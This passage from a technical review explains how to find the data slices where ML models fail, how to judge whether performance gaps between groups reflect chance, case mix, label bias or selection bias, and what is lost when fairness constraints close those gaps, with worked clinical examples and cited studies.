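Suppose two clusters of equal size contain similar-looking X-rays, and 90% of the patients in each have a collapsed lung. The model flags 10% of the first cluster and 90% of the second. For a patient with a collapsed lung whom the model missed, the label and prediction terms multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the first cluster and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the second. With γ = 1, the patient therefore has a 90% probability of belonging to the first cluster. If γ were 0, only appearance would count. If γ were very high, the members of a cluster might have little in common except a type of error.

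To describe a cluster, the algorithm averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. For a cluster of cars in snow, this removes most of what is typical of cars. The algorithm then searches a list of thousands of phrases and returns the one whose embedding best matches the remainder.

The choice of embedding strongly affects which failures are found. Earlier methods often used the internal activations of the model under test. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how staff took an image, so its activations may omit the differences that cause errors. Domino's results partly support this. On everyday photographs, the tested models' own activations scored nearly 15 points worse than embeddings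 from outside models. The gap was much smaller when a shortcut caused the errors, presumably because a model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it internally.

### Starting from a hypothesis or from concepts

SemSlicer starts with a criterion in words, whereas Domino proposes a cluster first and then looks for words to describe it. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a developer who notices that a toxic-comment detector has wrongly flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss related comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. SemSlicer turns the developer's criterion into a yes/no question. In its most accurate automatic version, a strong language model answers the question for eight examples, and a smaller model uses those examples as a guide to answer it for every comment.

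Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose true members they knew. The model under test did significantly worse than its average on 7 of them. SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all 7 failures and produced one false alarm, where the model was 70.6% accurate on the true slice, texts about gay people, but 63.8% accurate on SemSlicer's version. An inaccurate slice can therefore make a model appear to fail where it doesn't. Each slice of a 6,000-comment dataset cost about $1.70 to produce, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators. The main limitation is that someone must first form a hypothesis about where the model fails.

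A third approach is to look for the explanation in the model itself. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a mole, and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) alter each concept in turn and record how much the final prediction changes. They keep the concepts with the most influence on misclassified cases, cluster those cases by their scores on these concepts, and describe each cluster by the concepts that most determine which cases belong to it. The method requires a model of this kind and good concept labels. A hospital that has bought an ordinary model would have to build a concept version of it, and a failure that involves an unlisted concept could go unexplained.

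### Scoring the methods on planted failures

To score a slice discovery method, researchers need to know which failures it should find. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model does badly. They planted the slices by making a subtype rare, linking the label to an irrelevant feature, or adding wrong labels. Some of the models were real, and others were simulated, with errors outside the planted slices scattered at random so that they formed no other slice.

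The usual measure, *precision-at-10*, takes the ten cases that the method ranks as most typical of a discovered slice and calculates the share that belong to the planted one. If several discovered slices overlap with a planted slice, only the best match counts. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also ranked the correct name, or a synonym, first for 35% to 41% of the slices in everyday photographs. But when the cause was a shortcut, sorting the photographs into the four cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's clustering.

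Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compared four methods on dcbench, the public collection based on these settings. Their own method, MCSD, links each case to its nearest neighbours and looks for a set of cases with large errors and many links between them. Precision-at-10 was:

| Planted cause | MCSD | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
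| Shortcut | 47% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| Rare subtype | 61% | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Wrong labels | 61% | 52% | 43% | 29% |

The newest comparison, by Konforti and colleagues, uses four other datasets. It includes *HiBug2* (2025), which generates a list of attributes and checks combinations of them, and two methods that cluster the tested model's embeddings, GEORGE and the much simpler K-means. These are the results for concept models trained in two stages:

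| Planted failure | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on an untypical background | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Two unusual pairs of handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

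CB-SLICE has the best average, but the test gives it an advantage. In at least three of the datasets, the concepts supplied to the model include the feature that defines a planted failure, such as the background behind the bird. An unknown failure in a hospital would be harder to find, because the supplied concepts might not include the feature that defines it.

Precision-at-10 is also a lenient measure. On the bird photographs, seven of Domino's top ten cases typically belonged to the planted slice, but only 17% of the whole cluster did, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE, which probably benefits from clustering only misclassified cases. The measure also does not penalise a method for returning many useless clusters alongside one good one. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers rarely report the share of each planted slice that a method recovers because the result depends on how they match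 discovered slices to planted ones. A discovered slice may cover half of a planted one or merge two of them.

### Do people draw the right conclusions from a cluster?

A cluster is useful only if someone can work out what its examples have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students with machine-learning experience. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 everyday photographs, with an object-detection model's misses marked, and wrote down what kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's misses, but the students didn't know which were which.

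The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching photographs to test:

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Average number of the 20 photographs that fitted the description |
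|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. So Domino helped, but about a quarter of the testable conclusions people drew from it were wrong. The matching photographs came from the same collection that the algorithms searched, so results might be somewhat worse on entirely new data.

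The study also found that a cluster can be coherent without being a real failure, contrary to a common assumption. PlaneSpot's clusters looked as coherent as Domino's, but they led to fewer correct hypotheses. Across both methods, the number of photographs that fitted a description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. An algorithm may pick out the snowy photographs that the model got wrong and leave out the many snowy ones that the model got right. The hospital in the scanner example makes the same mistake when it looks only at the patients the model missed.

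People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each cluster. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different explanations for 30% of them. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more often than students looking at photographs, but this study can't show that.

Later user studies are smaller and inconclusive. In *HiBug2*, four practitioners all preferred the new tool to its predecessor on every criterion, but the study didn't measure whether their conclusions were correct. Yang and colleagues observed a single researcher, who asked SemSlicer for texts about gender and found that many only contained words like "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances, and a second search produced a more useful slice. Being able to revise a hypothesis and test it immediately may help people more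 than a better cluster would, but one case is very weak evidence.

### From a slice to a repair

A metric can show that a model does badly on a group, but developers need to know why in order to choose a fix. If a type of fracture is rare in the training data, they can collect more examples. If the labels are wrong, someone has to correct them, because more data labeled the same way won't help. If the model relies on chest drains, it needs training data in which drains don't predict the label.

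A model's errors may also have a different cause from the one evaluators expect. The bird dataset was designed to make models mistake land birds for water birds when there is water in the background. Yet the model that Konforti and colleagues examined classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly. One cluster of its errors consisted of land birds that it had misclassified as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Adding more photographs of land birds on water might not have corrected these errors.

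Error analysis doesn't provide a single number for comparing models, because the number of failures found depends on how finely the analyst divides the data, how large a gap counts as a failure, and how long the analyst looks. A model with ten known weaknesses may be safer than a model with two known weaknesses that nobody has examined closely for others. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security, because the tools will always miss some failures.

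Evaluators can measure any model on a slice once its definition is fixed. But if a hospital found the slice by searching the errors of its current model, it chose cases on which that model does especially badly. A replacement model with just as many weaknesses elsewhere would probably look better on that slice. To compare the two fairly, the hospital would have to search the errors of both models and then test both on all the slices it found, using data from new patients.

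## What does a difference in performance between groups show?

The hypothetical screening model catches 80% of the sick people in group A and 60% in group B. The model may be worse for group B, but the gap could also be due to chance in who was tested. The patients in the two groups could differ so much that even the best possible model would show a gap. Or the records could be wrong about who is sick, or leave some people out. Each explanation calls for a different response, and most of these problems can also hide a real gap.

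### Chance

Suppose a test includes 25 sick people from one group and the model flags 20 of them. The observed true positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. If the model flags 15 of the 25 sick people in another group, the two groups could easily have the same underlying rate. With 25 sick people in each group and rates near 80%, a gap has to exceed about 22 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 in each group, the threshold falls to 3.5 points. The invented test had 500 sick people in group A and 200 in group B, so the 95% interval for its 20-point gap runs from about 12 to 28 points, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

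Evaluators often compare the gap between groups with a fixed tolerance. Ferrara argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points. If two groups have 25 sick people each and identical true rates of 80%, the observed gap would exceed the tolerance more than a third of the time. If they have 5,000 sick people each and a true gap of 8 points, the observed gap would nearly always fall within the tolerance, although chance could not plausibly produce a gap that large. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) replaces the tolerance with a statistical test, which compares the gap with its standard error for large groups and uses a Bayesian calculation to give a range of plausible gaps for small ones.

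*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) goes further and counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't explain. For the invented model, that part would be about 12 of the 20 points. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero. This prevents false alarms, but a real 20-point gap between two groups with 25 sick people each would count as zero more than half the time, and a hospital could pass by testing very few people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes metrics that encourage evaluators to gather more data. One way to do this is to require evidence that a gap is below some limit, which a tiny sample can't provide.

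### Many groups at once

Two sexes, four racial categories and four age bands make 32 combined groups, and recording whether people have a disability doubles that to 64. As *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) points out, the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and some groups end up with too few people to measure.

The lowest of many scores tends to understate that group's true performance, as in the earlier example of ten hospitals, because the group with the lowest score was usually unlucky. The error is much larger when groups are small. If a model's true detection rate is 80% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 25 sick people, the lowest observed rate will average about 64% and the highest about 93%, a gap of 29 points when the true gap is zero.

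Running many statistical tests makes false alarms more likely. When no real gap exists, each test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests keeps the overall risk below 5%, but with 20 tests it widens each confidence interval by about half and makes real gaps harder to detect.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise differences across many groups, including the largest gap and the variance. All six overstated the true differences in simulations. A model can therefore look more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age groups simply because there are fewer people per language. For the variance, the size of the error is known. On average

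observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

If a model is 80% accurate for every group and each group has 50 people, the sampling variance of a group's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. Measured accuracy would then vary between groups with a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them.

An evaluator can subtract this term, but the usual way of calculating a confidence interval, the *bootstrap*, adds more noise. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test data to see how much a result varies, which roughly doubles the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally well-served groups of 50 people 1,000 times. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never included the true variance of zero, even after a correction for one source of noise. After a correction for both sources, it included zero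 99.7% of the time.

They also applied the method to a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. The uncorrected figures showed statistically significant differences in true positive rates between races and between age groups. After the correction, the intervals for these differences included zero. The smallest age group had only about 15 people in the test, so this result doesn't show that the model treats all the groups equally.

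### Steadier estimates for small groups

Evaluators often leave out small groups or merge them into "other", which hides how well the model performs on them. They can instead estimate a small group's performance by combining its results with information from larger groups. Suppose the average true positive rate is 80%, and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. A group with 25 sick people has an observed rate of 60%. Sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 8 points in a group of that size, so most of the shortfall is probably due to chance. The observed rate gets a weight of 5²/(5² + 8²) = 0.28 and the average gets the rest, so the estimate is 80 − 0.28 × 20, or about 74%. With 2,500 sick people, the observed rate would get a weight of 0.98, and the estimate would stay close to 60%.

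*Structured regression*, which Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, also uses what groups have in common. A regression predicts each group's result from its sex, race and age band, an indicator for the exact combination, and averages of relevant facts such as earlier hospital visits. It minimises

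sum over groups of (predicted − observed result)²/sampling variance + λ × sum of the sizes of the coefficients

When λ is zero, the regression reproduces the observed results, and when λ is very large, it gives every group the same estimate. The evaluator chooses the λ with which the regression best predicts held-out data. The estimate for older Hispanic women draws on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other older people, but with enough data it can still differ from all of them.

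Herlihy and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the model's performance on 73,988 admissions as the truth and drew 20 test samples of 5,000. A sample contained 32 combined groups. Nearly half had fewer than 25 people, and the group of Hispanic women over 80 had only six. Across six metrics, structured regression came much closer to the truth than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the truth about as often as they should. Two simpler methods that pull estimates towards the average, as in the calculation above, were about as accurate, but they have no standard procedure for confidence intervals.

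The drawback is that a group the model serves badly will tend to look better served than it is. On speech-recognition data, structured regression moved the high error rates for Black men and the low ones for white women towards the average. Evaluators can also easily overestimate their sample size. The 4,282 recordings in these data came from only 105 speakers. An analysis that treated recordings as independent found strong evidence (p < 0.001) that the combined effect of race and sex was greater than the sum of their separate effects, but an analysis by speaker did not.

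### Missing and incorrect group labels

Comparing performance between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that race and ethnicity may be missing or wrong in health records. Some evaluators instead infer group membership, for example from names and addresses, but Herlihy and colleagues warn that this is problematic.

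Random mistakes in group labels usually make a gap look smaller. If a fifth of the sick people labelled A really belong to B, and a fifth of those labelled B really belong to A, true positive rates of 80% and 60% appear as 76% and 64%. Missing labels can distort a gap in either direction. Suppose staff record group membership at a follow-up appointment, and half of the 80 sick people the model missed in group B never attend one. The evaluator then counts 120 caught and 40 missed in group B, a rate of 75%, and the gap with group A shrinks from 20 points to 5. Collecting more data in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

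### When the groups have different patients

A gap can be real and still not mean that the model is at fault. Suppose everyone has either a 20% or an 80% risk of a disease. A model knows each person's risk exactly and flags those at 80%. Half of group A is at high risk, but only a tenth of group B is. For 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged: sick, healthy | 400, 100 | 80, 20 |
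| Not flagged: sick, healthy | 100, 400 | 180, 720 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 2.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The model misses 69% of the sick people in group B, but no model using the same information could be more accurate. Most sick people in B belong to its large low-risk majority, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the healthy people in that majority. Accuracy is equal in the two groups only because the model happens to be right 80% of the time at both risk levels. If the lower risk were 5% instead of 20%, accuracy would be 87.5% in A and 93.5% in B.

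Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which metrics stay equal when a model makes the best possible predictions. The answer depends on how the groups differ and whether the model uses group membership:

| What differs between the groups | Does the same score mean the same risk? | Are error rates equal? |
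|---|---|---|
| How common each feature is | yes | not guaranteed |
| The risk that goes with the same features | if the model uses group | not guaranteed |
| The base rate, with the same signs of disease | if the model uses group | if the model does not use group |
| The signs of disease, with the same base rate | if the model uses group | not guaranteed |

The worked case belongs in the first row. The third row is the earlier case of a blood test that responds to the disease the same way in both groups. Giving the model each patient's group makes its risk estimates more accurate but can also make its error rates unequal. In all of these cases, the best possible model may perform better on average in some groups than in others, so Pfohl and colleagues consider equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness, even with large and representative datasets.

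### Reweighted evaluation

An evaluator can test whether a difference in case mix accounts for a gap by reweighting one group to match the other's mix. In the worked case, this means counting each high-risk person in group A as 0.2 people and each low-risk person as 1.8, so that a tenth of A is at high risk, as in B. The 400 high-risk sick people the model caught then count as 80, and the 100 low-risk sick people it missed count as 180. The true positive rate in A becomes 80/260, or 31%, the same as in B, so the case mix explains the whole gap.

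Now suppose the people in B whom the model rates as low-risk really have a 30% risk, because many of them work with a hazardous chemical that isn't in the records. The model would then catch 80 of 350 sick people in B, or 23%. The reweighted rate in A is still 31%, so the remaining 8 points must have another cause.

With many features, the weights come from a second model, as in the method of Cai and colleagues, except that this one estimates which group a person belongs to. Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, reweighted to resemble that group:

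remaining gap = group's result − reweighted result for the whole population

They prefer this to reweighting one group to match another, which can give a few unusual people very large weights. The evaluator can also match people on their true outcome or their score instead of their features. Matching on the score tests whether the same score means the same risk in every group.

A model may still be poor when no gap remains after reweighting. Suppose that in both groups a model catches 90% of cases of a disease's common form and 30% of cases of its rare form. If a tenth of the sick people in group A and half of those in group B have the rare form, the true positive rates are 84% and 60%. Reweighting A to match B's mix lowers A's rate to 60% and removes the gap, even if the model does badly on the rare form only because its training data contained too few examples. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge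 that their method can't distinguish this kind of poor fit from a limit that no model could overcome. To investigate which it is, a developer would have to try to build a better model for the rare form.

The simulations mostly agreed with the theory. For each way groups can differ, models were trained on 50,000 simulated people and tested on 20,000. For models that didn't use group membership, matching people on features removed the performance gaps when only the mix of features differed between groups, or when the groups' features overlapped so little that they revealed group membership.

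They then compared racial and ethnic groups in Californian census survey data, whose true causal structure is unknown. Differences in features accounted for much of the variation in performance when models predicted who earns more than $50,000, and adding race as an input helped only a little. When models predicted who has public health insurance, gaps generally remained after matching, and adding race improved predictions for nearly every group. The insurance result suggests that something missing from the records affects coverage differently across groups, so a developer should look for that before attributing the gaps to case mix.

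### When the label is wrong

A model can also pass these tests because they measure the wrong thing. A well-known example is the health-cost score mentioned earlier, which US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large hospital. The program automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for extra support, and the score did not use race as a feature.

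The score was fair when judged by its label, since Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the following year. But at the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty, distrust and discrimination.

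To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the swap used patients' actual illnesses, which no model knows in advance. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different labels, the change was smaller, though still large:

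| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

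Finding such a flaw requires a second measure of what the decision is about. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible labels that needs only 1,024 patients, but someone still has to think of the alternative labels and collect the data for them. In criminal justice there may be no alternative label, because records show arrests rather than offences.

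Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the choice of features can reduce or worsen the effects of a flawed label. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences per arrest, yet is more likely to be arrested again. If people in both areas are about equally inclined to offend, including the area in a model will improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic version of the health-cost data. A model trained to predict costs without using past costs or demographic features identified more patients with high needs and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. Removing group membership may therefore help when the label is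 flawed, although it can widen a gap when the label is sound, as in the glaucoma example.

### When people are missing from the data

*Selection bias* arises when the people in the data differ systematically from those the model will be used on. Suppose that, among people with a certain test result, 40% are sick in both groups. The hospital's records include everyone in group A and all the healthy people in group B, but only half of the sick people in B, because the other half never see a doctor. Of 1,000 people in B with this result, the records contain 200 who are sick and 600 who are healthy. A model that uses group membership will estimate the risk as 40% in A and 25% in B.

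The hospital can't discover the mistake by testing the model on other patients from the same records. A quarter of the recorded patients in B with this result are sick, so the model looks calibrated. The records would look the same if the risk in B really were 25% and nobody were missing, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two situations, however large the sample. The hospital needs outside information, such as a survey that tests people who never came in.

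How missing people affect a model's calibration depends on what determines who is missing. According to Pfohl and colleagues, a model that makes the best use of both features and group membership remains well calibrated if only one of those two affects who enters the data. If only the outcome affects who enters, people with the same score still have the same risk in both groups, but the score misstates that risk. If the outcome affects entry together with features or group membership, people with the same score may have different risks in the two groups. In one of their simulations, people with the outcome had a 50% chance of entering the data in one group and 25% in the other, while everyone else had an 80% chance. The models' calibration in the full population matched these predictions.

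### Is an explained gap acceptable?

Herlihy and colleagues test for what they call "benign" explanations of a performance gap, such as poorer sound quality in one group's recordings, but they add that these explanations do not lessen the harm.

A difference in case mix can result from injustice. In the worked case, the model could not identify 180 of the sick people in group B. Suppose this is because people in B have had fewer medical tests, so their records contain less information. Even though the model makes the best possible use of those records, its decisions cause people who lacked care in the past to miss it again. That gives the hospital a good reason to act, but adjusting the threshold would be a crude way to do it, because catching the 180 would require flagging another 900 people, 720 of them healthy. Offering those 900 a cheap further test would address the disadvantage more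 directly.

Pfohl and colleagues assume in their analysis that accurate predictions serve the goal of fairness. They think this is reasonable when people at higher risk benefit more from the intervention and there is room for everyone who would benefit, but they warn against taking it for granted. A programme with limited places, like the one that used the health-cost score, does not meet the second condition. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should also ask who chose a system's objective and what the alternatives were, because a statistically balanced model can still serve a punitive welfare policy.

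An institution isn't necessarily obliged to make up for every disadvantage it finds in its data. For example, a lender may leave people worse off by approving loans they can't repay. The duty to act is clearest when the institution helped cause the disadvantage, as when a health system that has spent less on Black patients uses that lower spending as evidence that they need less help.

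## What is lost when a model is trained to close the gap between groups?

Suppose the hospital's screening model catches 80% of the sick people in group A and 60% in group B. The hospital has ruled out chance, bad records and case mix as explanations, and decides to close the gap. It can change the training data, the training objective, or how it turns the model's scores into decisions.

### Methods for closing a gap

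*Reweighting* changes how much each person counts in training. Kamiran and Calders proposed methods of this kind in 2012. A common version gives each person the weight

(share of people in their group) × (share of people with their outcome)/(share of people with both)

In the example, half of all people are in group B, 35% of all people are sick, and 10% are sick members of B, so each sick member of B counts as 0.5 × 0.35/0.10 = 1.75 people. With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 35%, so group membership on its own no longer predicts the disease. But the real base rates are 20% in B and 50% in the other group, so the scores will tend to be badly calibrated for real patients.

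A *penalty* makes inequality count as a kind of error during training. An ordinary algorithm minimises the average loss, which measures how far the scores are from the true outcomes. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained models to minimise

average loss + λ × R

where R measures how badly the model violates a fairness metric and λ sets how much that matters. One version of R for equal opportunity is

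R = sum over groups of (average score of the group's sick people − average score of all sick people)²

In the screening example, sick people score 0.68 on average in A, 0.54 in B and 0.64 overall, so R = 0.04² + 0.10² = 0.0116. (In training, Pfohl and colleagues used the logarithms of the scores.) If λ is very large, the algorithm will make these averages equal even if the scores then barely predict who is sick.

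*Group-specific thresholds* leave the model alone and change only the cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to choose them in 2016, and Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extended the method to allow a tolerance. It relies on the *ROC curve*, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. These are the points for the screening model:

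| Who is flagged | Group A: false positive rate, true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Scores of 0.80 | 20%, 80% | 3.75%, 60% |
| Scores of 0.20 and above | 100%, 100% | 28.75%, 85% |
| Everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Straight lines join the points, because the hospital can flag a random share of the people with a given score. In each group it can reach any point on or below that group's curve, but none above it. Equalised odds requires the same point in both groups, so that point must lie on or below both curves. The most accurate one is where the curves first cross, at a false positive rate of 18.75% and a true positive rate of 75%. To reach it, the hospital must flag a random 15 in 16 of the people in A who score 0.80. In B it must flag everyone who scores 0.80 and a random 60% of those who score 0.20.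 Patients may well object to such a lottery. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which a tolerance of 5 points removes the need for one.

### The most accurate way to be equal

Equal opportunity is less demanding, since only the true positive rates must match. The hospital can lower the rate in A to 60%, raise the rate in B to 80%, or set both rates to the same value somewhere in between.

| Rule | Sick people caught in A (of 500) | Sick people caught in B (of 200) | False alarms | Accuracy |
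|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 400 | 120 | 130 | 84.5% |
| Equal opportunity, lowering A | 300 | 120 | 105 | 80.8% |
| Equal opportunity, raising B | 400 | 160 | 290 | 78.5% |
| Equalised odds | 375 | 150 | 244 | 79.1% |
| At least 75% caught in each group | 400 | 150 | 250 | 80.0% |

The second row is a case of levelling down. The hospital misses 100 more sick people in A, and nobody in B is better off. With these scores, this is still the most accurate way to equalise the true positive rates. Lowering A's rate adds 100 missed cases and removes 25 false alarms, a net increase of 75 errors. Raising B's rate removes 40 missed cases but adds 160 false alarms, a net increase of 120 errors.

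The *Pareto front* is the set of models for which no metric can be improved without worsening another. If the two metrics are accuracy and the gap in true positive rates, the front for these scores runs from the original model (a gap of 20 points and 84.5% accuracy) to the levelled-down one (no gap and 80.8%). Each point by which the gap is closed lowers accuracy by about 0.19 points. The rule that raises B is not on the front, because it has the same gap as the levelled-down rule and lower accuracy. A hospital that chose from this front would therefore never consider it, even though it finds 140 more sick people than the levelled-down rule.

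The front changes if a missed case counts for more than a false alarm. If a missed case does more than about 1.3 times as much harm, raising B becomes the less harmful way to reach equality. Few doctors would put the ratio below 1.3 for a serious disease.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies the front over all possible decision rules, however developers build them. It proves that for a wide range of fairness metrics, the rules on the front apply group-specific thresholds to each person's probability of the outcome. A model trained with a penalty can therefore end up applying different thresholds to different groups, and the paper gives an example where this happens even though the model is never given group membership. For some metrics, such as predictive parity, the thresholds may be upper limits, so the optimal rule selects people who are less likely to have the outcome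 over those most likely to have it, which can be very hard to defend to the people passed over.

### The objection to levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down is a predictable result of how researchers define success. Researchers usually report inequality as one number, the difference between groups, and prefer the most accurate model that makes this difference small. This favours changing whichever decisions can be changed with the least loss of accuracy, whether or not the changes help anyone.

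Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is a model that underestimates Black patients' risk of lung cancer. Developers can flag more Black patients, accepting some false alarms, until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. Up to that point, the change helps Black patients. If a gap remains, developers can close it only by reclassifying some high-risk white patients as low-risk, which leaves more cancers undiagnosed and doesn't help Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that this can cause resentment and stigma, and that it misses a chance to fix the causes of the gap, such as poor data or poor access to care.

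Some egalitarian philosophers hold that equality is good in itself, so levelling down makes things better in one respect, but very few hold that equality is all that matters. A hospital that levelled down would need to show that some further good outweighs the missed cancers, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers rarely collect the evidence needed to show this.

It is harder to say how common the problem is in practice. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The examples achieved equality partly by improving the worse-off group's rate and partly by reducing the better-off group's. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether the reductions were avoidable. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues' study of image-recognition models, in which most fairness methods narrowed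 the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate in every group.

The same thing can happen with burdens. If the table described detention before trial, a court could equalise the false positive rates by detaining 130 more people in group B who would not have reoffended.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, for example that the model must catch at least 75% of the sick in every group. In the last row of the table, the hospital meets this standard by catching 30 more sick people in B without changing any decision in A, though a gap of 5 points remains. Another option is to make the worst group's rate as high as possible. Wilms and Heitz show that their result about thresholds covers both aims, and GroupDRO, a training method in the next section, pursues the second directly. Neither aim is enough, because flagging everyone produces a true positive rate of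 100% in every group, so the hospital also has to decide how many false alarms it will accept.

### Penalties in clinical models

In the largest clinical test of penalties among these studies, Pfohl and colleagues found substantial drawbacks. They used records from Stanford's hospitals (198,644 patients), a US insurance database (about 8.1 million) and an intensive-care database (26,170). The models predicted outcomes such as death, a long stay or readmission within 30 days, and the groups were defined by race and ethnicity, sex or age. They tried six penalties at ten strengths for each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping.

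With few exceptions, stronger penalties for unequal error rates steadily worsened performance in every group, including the groups they were supposed to help. Calibration generally worsened too. In one case, the strongest penalty for violating equal opportunity between the sexes slightly increased the violation it was meant to reduce, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. For readmission at Stanford, the AUROC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69. But the test set would have contained only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, so the improvement may be due to chance.

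These results probably overstate the loss caused by equality itself. The penalties compared whole distributions of scores, or their averages, instead of error rates at one threshold. Fully equal distributions among both sick and healthy people would require identical ROC curves, which is much stricter than equal error rates at one threshold. Pfohl and colleagues also kept the training settings they had chosen for the unpenalised model, which may not suit a penalised one. They point out that training with a fairness constraint instead of a penalty might lead to a smaller loss.

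### Equal error rates or accurate risks?

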